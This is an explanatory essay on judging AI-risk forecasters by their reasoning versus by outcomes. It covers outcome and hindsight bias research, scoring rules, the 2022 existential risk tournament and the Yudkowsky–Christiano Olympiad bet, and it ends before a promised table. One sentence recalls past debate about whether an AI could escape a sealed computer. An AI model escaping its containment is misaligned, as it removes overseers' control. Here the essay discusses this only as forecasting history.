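# Judging people who reason about AI risk by how they reasoned or by how things turned out

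## What it means to judge a reasoner by process or by outcome

People who make claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely, and much of their disagreement is about the future. Someone deciding whom to believe can look at how each person reasoned or wait to see what happens. A *process standard* is a test of a reasoner that uses only what they knew, did and said before anyone knew the result. An *outcome verdict* is a judgment based on whether the claim came true or the decision turned out well.

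A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance was not necessarily wrong if it then happened, since she expected such events to happen one time in ten and this may have been that time. A colleague who said 60% looks better in hindsight, but he may have been guessing. How an observer should judge the forecaster depends on what else the observer knows, such as what evidence she had, how she interpreted it, and how often the other events she gave a 10% chance happened.

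A similar real case comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. They forecast, among other things, when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Nobody can tell from the 2.3% alone whether the superforecasters overlooked evidence available in 2022 or weighed it well and were surprised.

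### Good and bad process, good and bad results

Decision analysts regard the distinction as elementary. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote one of them, Ward Edwards, as saying that every real decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. Poker players call it "resulting" when someone judges a decision by its result. The former professional player Annie Duke explains the term in *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (Nautilus, 2017) by comparing poker with chess. A chess player who loses can be fairly sure that she made a bad move and can look for it, but a poker player can lose a hand she played perfectly.

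A single hand of poker can show every combination of good or bad decision and good or bad outcome. One player holds two aces, the best possible starting hand, and bets all her chips. Her opponent calls with a seven and a two of different suits, which is about the worst. The aces will win roughly seven times in eight.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Deserved win: she bets on the aces and they hold up | Bad beat: she bets on the aces and loses |
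| **Bad process** | Dumb luck: he calls with a seven and a two and wins | Just deserts: he calls with a seven and a two and loses |

The statistician Mark Otto gives the four cells these names in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). Dumb luck worries him most, because a player who wins with a bad hand collects the chips before anyone notices the mistake, and then plays the same way again.

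Outside card games, it is often hard to say which row a decision belongs in. Otto's example is the management of duck hunting in the United States. In a dry year with few ducks, the managers' model prescribed permissive hunting rules, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would teach them a lot. The technical team accepted this, and later learned that none of the regulators had made full use of the permission. Otto leaves open whether the team decided well or the regulators' restraint saved it from a bad decision, and knowing how the ducks fared would not settle the question.

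### What to judge, and why

Beliefs, decisions and people have to be judged differently. Judging a belief, such as that a flood has a 10% chance of happening, means asking whether the evidence supported it. Judging a decision also means considering the stakes. A householder who puts the chance of a flood at 10% may be right to buy insurance and also right not to move house. Two people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 10% can sensibly back the same inexpensive precaution, and two people who agree on the risk can disagree about what to do. A judgment of a person covers many beliefs and decisions, so it should rest on more than one of them. To use Duke's example, we can learn little about how someone drives from one accident, but a good deal from fifteen in a year.

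The purpose of the judgment also matters. Baron and Hershey distinguish giving credit or blame from rating the quality of someone's thinking, and they allow that it can make sense to punish people more heavily for worse consequences. Outsiders seldom know what the person knew, so the severity of the damage is a clue to negligence, and a rule tied to damage may also set clearer precedents. It is therefore consistent to say that an AI company made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had and that it should pay for the harm.

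Deciding whom to trust next is a different task, in which results count as evidence. How much they add depends on what the judge already knows. Baron and Hershey separate what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If a surgeon's patient dies and the judge has not seen the file, the death is some reason to suspect that the file contained a warning. If the judge has read everything the surgeon read, the death is no further evidence about the quality of the decision, and a judge who marks the surgeon down anyway shows outcome bias.

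People also judge in order to learn. Baron and Hershey note that a player learns about a deck from a drawn card only if she doesn't already know the deck's make-up. So the Olympiad result could rightly change a forecaster's view of how fast AI improves at mathematics, even if her reasoning in 2022 was faultless. But hiding the result can help people learn how good a decision was. Duke says that strong players who want advice on a hand describe the situation in detail up to the decision, and may leave out what they did next.

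### Calibration, likelihood ratios and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so no one can judge it from a single forecast of 10%. It is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the days when it rains.

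A single result can still shift an observer's opinion, and the *likelihood ratio* measures by how much. It is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under another. Suppose an observer thinks that events the forecaster from the opening puts at 10% happen either 10% or 40% of the time. The event occurred, which is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times as probable under the second hypothesis. If the observer was 90% confident in her calibration, the odds that she is calibrated fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which lowers that confidence to about 69%. On the Olympiad question, the likelihood ratio is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7, in favor of the experts' number over the superforecasters'.

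The *Brier score* turns a forecast and a result into a penalty: the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from a public forecasting site, give the common version, which adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question the score then runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who says 75% and sees the event occur scores

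(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the event had not occurred, the forecaster who said 75% would have scored 1.125. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way. A forecaster who said 10% scores 1.62 if the event happens, which looks very bad, and 0.02 if it does not. If she is well calibrated, the events she gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and her average score on them is 0.18. Some writers count only the error on the event itself, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. That halves every figure (the 75% forecast scores 0.0625 when the event happens) and makes 1 the worst possible score, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same scale.

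Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A simpler rule would award each forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. According to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another forecasting site, this rule is not "proper", meaning that it does not reward people for stating what they believe. Someone who believes 75% and reports *r* can expect 0.75*r* + 0.25(1 − *r*) points. This sum grows with *r*, so her best choice is to report 100%. Under the Brier rule, her expected penalty is 0.5 if she reports 100% and 0.375 if she reports 75%, which is the lowest she can get with any answer.

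An average Brier score combines several qualities, such as calibration and discrimination. Statisticians can separate these, but the usual methods assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, like rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that these methods do not carry over easily to questions that cover different topics and time spans. Forecasts about AI vary in both ways.

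### Why AI risk strains both kinds of judgment

The first difficulty in judging by either process or outcome is that there is no run of similar cases. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts a strong poker professional's edge over a merely competent player at around 5% of the money wagered, and estimates that luck swamps skill below about a hundred thousand hands. With the arrival of powerful AI, the post says, "we get one hand", so apparent success or failure is weak evidence of how skilled someone is. This weakens judgments by outcome, but it also makes process standards hard to establish. Poker players learn which habits work by seeing the results over many hands, and nobody has a comparable record for habits of thinking about something that has never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject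 current probability estimates as a guide for governments, while granting that concrete evidence may come too late.

Judging by outcome also requires waiting. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the next batch falls due in 2030. Long waits give forecasters few chances to correct themselves, and they also distort comparisons between forecasters in the meantime. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe, such as a pandemic, each year. Until the first catastrophe, which takes about fifty years on average, a forecaster who says 2% has a worse record than one who says 0%.

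The Brier score barely corrects this when a catastrophe happens. Over 49 years without a catastrophe and one with, the forecaster at 2% collects a total penalty of 1.96 and the forecaster at 0% a total of 2.00. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer a logarithmic rule for rare disasters, under which a forecaster scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under that rule, the forecaster at 2% ends the fifty years at about −4.9, while the forecaster at 0% ends at minus infinity, a score that no later forecasts can raise.

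Warnings also change the outcomes they warn of. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 30% chance if nobody acts and a 3% chance if people take precautions, while a skeptic gives it 1% in either case. People take the precautions and no disaster happens. The first person gave that result a 97% chance and the skeptic gave it 99%, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so the result is almost no evidence of who was right. Many onlookers will still see the warning as a false alarm. One could instead ask for the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but, as Sempere observes, that question can never resolve once somebody does. Karger and colleagues add that a forecaster who correctly foresees a disaster that people could have averted has little reason to celebrate.

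A warning can also speed up the thing it warns about. Sempere reproduces a February 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that such AI would probably kill everyone. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped cause some of the fast progress that might seem to vindicate his warning.

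Extinction is the extreme case, because it would leave nobody to judge the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 20% chance will receive a Brier penalty of 0.08, and one who gave it 0% will receive none. If humanity died out, the second forecaster's penalty would be 2.00, but nobody would see it. Every score anyone can read on this question therefore favors the lower forecast, so the Brier rule no longer rewards honesty. The organizers of the 2022 tournament knew this and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, tied most of the prize money to persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and good guesses at what other participants would say. Karger and colleagues favor rewarding such guesses because this gives feedback within days, though they concede that agreement between teams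 may reflect a shared misconception.

Events can still settle some claims about AI, as they did with the Olympiad question, which resolved in three years. But questions that resolve soon may have little bearing on the ones people care about, and it is hard to find events that are both informative and likely enough to be worth watching for. Karger and colleagues use nuclear war as an example. Observers would learn a great deal about the risk of extinction from a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, but such an attack will almost certainly not happen. They would learn very little from a naval skirmish in the South China Sea, which may well happen.

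### Four procedural standards

Events have settled so few of the largest claims about AI that disputes about who reasons well about it tend to focus on how people reason. People disagree about whether those who meet the following four standards judge better or have only picked up the manners of a group that values those standards.

- **Explicit models:** reasoners should write down the assumptions and numbers from which their forecast follows by calculation, so that others can alter one and see what moves.
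- **Stated conditions for changing one's mind:** they should say in advance what evidence would lead them to a different view.
- **Named cruxes:** they should identify the questions whose answers would change their view on the matter in dispute.
- **Answers to the strongest objections:** they should reply to the best case that informed opponents can make, even when a weaker one is easier to knock down.

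## Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People who know how things turned out are poor judges of what came before, which is one reason to test people by how they reasoned. Psychologists have measured two errors of this kind. *Outcome bias* is rating the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds no information about that quality. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating, after learning the result, how likely it looked beforehand.

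Outcome bias and hindsight bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills 8% of those who have it, and the patient dies. A reviewer with only outcome bias remembers the 8% correctly and agrees that the risk was worth taking, but still gives the surgeon a poor mark because the patient died. A reviewer with only hindsight bias now thinks the danger had looked more like 20%. She would have accepted even that risk for this patient, so she rates the recommendation exactly as she would have if he had lived.

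Hindsight bias and outcome bias often combine. A third reviewer might also misremember the danger as 20%, decide that 20% was too much, and condemn the surgeon. Her rating is reasonable given her estimate, but the estimate is wrong. Baron and Hershey therefore distinguish a result's direct effect on a rating from its effect through the judge's estimate of the probabilities. They wanted to measure the direct effect, so they told their subjects the probabilities.

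### Experiments on outcome bias

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they were told to rate the thinking behind it.

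Every student saw both versions of the case, placed far apart in the list, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, the students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in only 9%. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight were confident they had ignored the results, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

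| Experiment | Subjects | What they rated | Average gap between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25 of the same 29 | The physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 3.4 |
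| 5 | 111 | Willingness to let another student choose for them | More willing after wins, less after losses |

Subjects in the third experiment had the least justification for judging a decision by its outcome. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and subjects were to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that he knew nothing they did not. They rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even when he took the safe $200, their ratings depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

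In the fifth experiment, the worse decision had the better result. Each subject imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary, with half its cards red, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown makeup. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck and won, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Switching was a mistake, because the first red card suggested that the mystery deck held more red cards than the ordinary one. In the matching version, the student drew a black card from the mystery deck, sensibly switched, and lost again. After the two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

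Baron and Hershey could only partly explain why people judge decisions by their outcomes. A death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment, subjects gave more weight to arguments that fitted the result, but only when the physician, rather than the patient, made the decision. Some subjects in the fourth experiment and its pilot seemed to think of luck as a trait, and one wrote that a good result shows a physician has good luck with decisions.

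These were small groups of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis. This time each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. This is also closer to ordinary life, where a decision has one result. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before rating it.

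The gap between ratings after a success and after a failure was larger than in 1988. When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). When the patient had decided, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The original experiment found differences of 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the figures closely, because the designs differ and their own study used a single scenario. Their study also had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

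Most of these participants thought the result should count, which complicates the usual account, in which people judge by results despite agreeing that they shouldn't. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), all four groups averaged above 4. They answered after giving their rating, so some may have been defending what they had just done. Only 44 people said results should not count, and they too rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. Telling people that good decisions can end badly may therefore not be enough to change how they judge, since many of them think the ending matters anyway.

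### Experiments on hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his doctoral research. Wohlstetter showed how people afterward blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments he designed to produce this effect of hindsight.

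Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage mentioned four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Five groups of students judged how likely each ending was, given the passage. One group wasn't told what had happened. The other four each read an added last sentence that reported a different ending as true, so three of them had false information.

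Students who had not read how the conflict ended put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. The estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who had read no ending and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The students also reinterpreted the evidence. Those who believed that the British had won thought it more important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

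Such a rise need not be an error, because a reader might learn something about mountain warfare from news of a Gurkha victory. Fischhoff's other two experiments are better evidence of bias. In the second, he told the students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the reported ending still rose by 9.2 points. In the third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending and so could not have learned anything from it, and the rise was 8.7 points.

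Two reviews have pooled the studies that followed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 of them and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the result and judging it likely. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of nobody in some conditions and of at most 7% to 27% of people in others. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, so the two results are similar. With an effect of 0.39, the average person who knows the result gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

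Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online catalog of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the catalog records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures.

The pooled evidence suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest, and the effect is too small to justify assuming that any particular person who finds an event predictable in retrospect is mistaken.

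### When a result is fair evidence

The main objection to all this is that people who judge by results are often reasoning well. It runs as follows:

1. The quality of a decision depends on what the decider knew or could easily have found out.
2. People who judge the decision later often don't know all of that.
3. Bad results are more common when a decider ignored a warning, or never looked for one, than when the decider was careful.
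4. So a bad result gives such a judge some reason to think that the decision was bad.
5. A judge who lowers her rating for that reason, and by no more than it warrants, is using evidence and is not biased.

Baron and Hershey accept this argument. They say that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably start by assuming that somebody made a bad decision. They add that outcomes matter more when decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew. The argument may also explain part of what the experiments found. In both the original study and the replication, the outcome affected participants' judgments more when a physician had made the decision than when the patient had. A physician might well know something about the case that the description left out, so some participants may have been drawing a sensible inference.

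But the argument fails if either the second or the third premise is false. Nobody who watches a fair roulette wheel can learn from where it stops whether the gambler bet wisely, and the subjects in the gambling experiment still rated winners far above losers. In the fourth experiment, the instructions said that the physician had no further information and did not perform the operation, and the gap shrank but did not disappear. The argument also leaves open how much to lower the rating, which depends on how much more often careless deciders get bad results than careful ones. Baron and Hershey suspect that people overdo it even when the result is relevant. (Whether someone can deserve more blame for the same conduct because of bad luck is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as moral luck.)

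Hindsight can be defended in a similar way. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has come across four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. When she hears of another Gurkha victory, she can properly raise her estimate for the next such war from 50% to 60%, since they have now won three out of five. But she can't properly claim that she would have said 60% all along. The learning and the error may be hard to separate in practice. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who learned some true values misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth, and also made better estimates of new items.

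### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Both errors, and the defense of judging by results, bear on a late 2025 argument about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been a major funder of AI safety work. The argument took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that around 2020 the foundation had expected powerful AI too late, had underestimated the chance that it would be ruinous, and had let these badly reasoned beliefs control its funding. He cited a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, drawing on comparisons with biology, gave a median estimate of about 30 years until transformative AI, and a report in which Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He asked insiders for evidence that people with more alarming views had controlled substantial funds before OpenAI released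 ChatGPT in November 2022.

The commenters disagreed about what the foundation had believed and, even more, about whether it mattered. One with some inside knowledge accepted "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% chance of ruin as a fair summary, but thought these numbers had little effect on grants for technical research because funders prefer to act on the scenarios they can still influence. Another believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks, and cited a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders. Karnofsky gave AI of this kind more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036 and wrote that this belief was important to the priority he gave the cause.

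People on both sides appealed to how things had turned out. The first commenter said that the foundation's early effort on the possibility of AI within two decades "looks like a great call in hindsight". Yudkowsky described his own 2021 critique of Cotra's report as "clearly correct in retrospect". But AI's arrival date, which would settle the matter, is still unknown, and the news of fast progress that people had in 2025 was only evidence about it. Cotra's median was 2050, and a third commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. This commenter thought Yudkowsky's date would prove the better one if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrived before 2037, and gave that a 55% chance, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed to know the date, only that Cotra's premises were false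 and her timeline too long.

Yudkowsky also claimed that the report's reasoning was obviously wrong at the time. Hindsight can't support or refute that, but anyone can test it by reading the report, because Cotra published her assumptions. For the same reason, later progress in AI is little evidence of how well she argued. The objection's second premise has more force for the grants, because outsiders did not see how the foundation chose them. The results of those grants are therefore some evidence about the quality of the choices. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of drawing others into AI. If that is accurate, the public record understates how seriously some of them took short timelines.

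Yudkowsky had explained the danger of judging this way in an earlier essay on the same forum, *Hindsight bias*. Other people who work on AI risk have judged themselves in the same way. Many did not foresee how much ChatGPT would raise public concern, or that companies would routinely connect early general-purpose systems to the internet, after years of debate about whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer. The feeling afterward that a little more effort would have been enough is weak evidence, since hindsight bias would produce it whether or not it was true. Better evidence is that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that commercial and military pressure would push developers to release their systems and let them act on their own. Their argument shows that the idea was available, but not that it looked likely, because people were making many other predictions at the time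 and most readers have forgotten the ones that failed.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to write forecasts down with a date. Fischhoff describes a study in which he and Ruth Beyth asked people, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. A written record removes this particular error because nobody has to rely on memory.

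Dates mattered in the LessWrong thread too. Commenters thought a statement by Karnofsky on the odds of an AI takeover was from December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, until one of them traced it to a post from that August. But a publication date may not show when the work was done. A report by Tom Davidson that implied faster progress than Cotra's came out two months after ChatGPT, and one commenter argued that he must have done most of the work before ChatGPT, since the foundation's reports usually took more than a year. Even with good records, a reader who knows the result can still find an old forecast foolish.

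To judge reasoning without hindsight bias, a grader needs to be ignorant of the result. Fischhoff's instruction to disregard the ending reduced its effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could easily be chance. His students who did not know the ending could not be swayed by it, and the same is true of reviewers who don't know the result. It is hard to find a grader who has not heard of ChatGPT, but reviewers can grade an argument about AI before later events bear on it. Open Philanthropy sent its large reports to outside experts before publication, and reviews of that kind record a judgment that later news can't alter.

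Judges who already know the result can still list what else might have happened. Fischhoff suggests that hindsight bias arises partly because people who know the ending find it hard to imagine another. In 1988, the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and the supposedly correct diagnosis, and asked how likely they would have thought that diagnosis was. Those who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. The evidence on reducing outcome bias is more indirect. Baron and Hershey's first subjects, who saw each case end both well and badly, gave the two versions equal ratings 46% of the time. The gap between ratings of decisions that ended well and badly was larger among Aiyer and colleagues' participants, who saw only one ending, although the studies differ in other ways. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a 2016 study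 in which people showed less outcome bias after experimenters drew their attention to what the deciders intended. Someone rating Cotra's report today could use both methods by first setting out what she was trying to estimate, and then asking what grade the report would deserve if AI progress had stalled in 2021.

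## How much a resolved prediction reveals about the forecaster

A judge who avoids both outcome bias and hindsight bias still has to decide how much a result should count. When two forecasters have each given a probability for the same event, the judge can use probability theory to calculate this exactly. The result should usually change the judge's view of the forecasters less than people expect.

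### One result and two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives an event the probability *a* and another gives it *b*, and an observer wants to know whose probabilities to trust. Let A be the hypothesis that the first forecaster's numbers are right, and B the hypothesis that the second's are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each hypothesis once the event E has happened:

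P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E)

P(A) is the probability the observer gave to A beforehand, and P(E | A) is the probability of the event if A is true. Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E), which the observer may have no idea of:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

If the first forecaster's numbers are right, the event had probability *a*, so P(E | A) is *a*. Likewise, P(E | B) is *b*. If the event happens, the observer multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, to get the new odds. If it doesn't happen, the multiplier is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). When several results are independent, the observer multiplies their ratios together.

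The rule only compares the two forecasters with each other. Both may be poor, and a third person may have done better than either.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does, made such a comparison possible in November 2021. They looked for a question on which their views implied different predictions and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for such a test. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after an email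 exchange Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

It mattered that Yudkowsky's number was exact, because "at least 16%" is compatible with both 16% and 40%, which are two and five times Christiano's 8%. Christiano had invited him to name a higher figure publicly, so that Yudkowsky could gain more if the event happened and Christiano could gain more if it did not.

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. According to the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked on that year's problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. The ratio of Yudkowsky's probability to Christiano's is 16/8, so an observer who had trusted the two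 men equally should now favor Yudkowsky's numbers by 2 to 1, while one who had trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much.

Christiano had worked this out beforehand in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, since the ratio of their probabilities for that outcome was 92/84, or about 1.1. The stakes were uneven because both men thought a gold was unlikely, so neither would have been surprised if no AI won one.

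Even the figure of 2 to 1 depends on which of Christiano's statements counts. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled that his first estimate for success by the end of 2025 was less than 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores that earn medals. Against 4%, Yudkowsky's 16% would have given odds of 4 to 1. The deadline was also unclear, since Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano was predicting what an AI built before the contest could do. If the first success had come in the autumn, that difference of a few months could have decided the bet.

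Christiano at first wrote that observers who had given the two men equal weight should afterward give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this was far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote with a warning. He explained that each man had spent only a few hours on the question, while people really want to know whose general picture of AI is better. Suppose that, worked out carefully, Yudkowsky's picture supported a forecast of 13% and Christiano's supported 11%. The outcome would then favor Yudkowsky's picture by a factor of 13/11, or about 1.2, however far apart the quick estimates were.

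The event was also a poor test of what they disagreed about. Christiano wrote that it had little bearing on whether progress in AI is continuous or how well trends predict it, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. A former Olympiad medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest added that some years' problems suit a machine, and he thought a program built to solve geometry problems and certain kinds of equation might have solved five of the six problems in 2015 without any general mathematical ability. OpenAI described its model as general rather than built for the task, so this did not happen, but a specialized program could have decided which of the two forecasters won.

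Christiano expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky from the result. He wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time, from 30% to 50%.

A commenter on Christiano's post who gave 30% may have gained the most from the result, which favors the commenter over Yudkowsky by 30/16, or almost 2 to 1, and over Christiano by almost 4 to 1. When asked to explain the number, the commenter could offer only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Nobody can tell whether that intuition reflected an understanding of the field or was a lucky guess, because the commenter gave no reasoning to examine.

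### How many results it takes

One result seldom separates two forecasters, but many can. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, that one forecaster says 70% every time, and that her rival always says 50%. Whenever such an event happens, the odds in her favor grow by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Whenever one fails to happen, they shrink by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the average gain per question is

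0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082.

An observer who starts at even odds needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, to reach 20 to 1. At an average of 0.082 per question, the expected total reaches 3.0 after about 36 questions. Because of luck, the odds still fall short of 20 to 1 in slightly more than half of all runs of 36 questions, and in about one run in eleven they favor the rival who said 50%.

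The number depends heavily on the two forecasts. The table lists it for several pairs, assuming that the first forecaster in each pair is right and that the questions are independent.

| Better forecaster says | Rival says | Questions needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 50% | 36 |
| 16% | 8% | 87 |
| 70% | 60% | 139 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 233 |

Yudkowsky and Christiano would therefore have needed dozens of bets like theirs, and they had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends, or a company spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano would have bet on fast economic growth, but he could not find terms that gave Yudkowsky much chance of winning before the world was close to ending. As the last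 row of the table shows, someone who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2% would need more than two centuries to show that she is a better forecaster than someone who puts it at 0.5%.

### What the 2022 tournament found

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had answers, so its forecasters can be compared on more than one result. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

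Both groups had underestimated AI. Besides the Olympiad, the participants had forecast the best AI scores on three standard tests: MATH, mathematics competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups had assigned the probabilities in the table to what happened. The last column gives the likelihood ratio.

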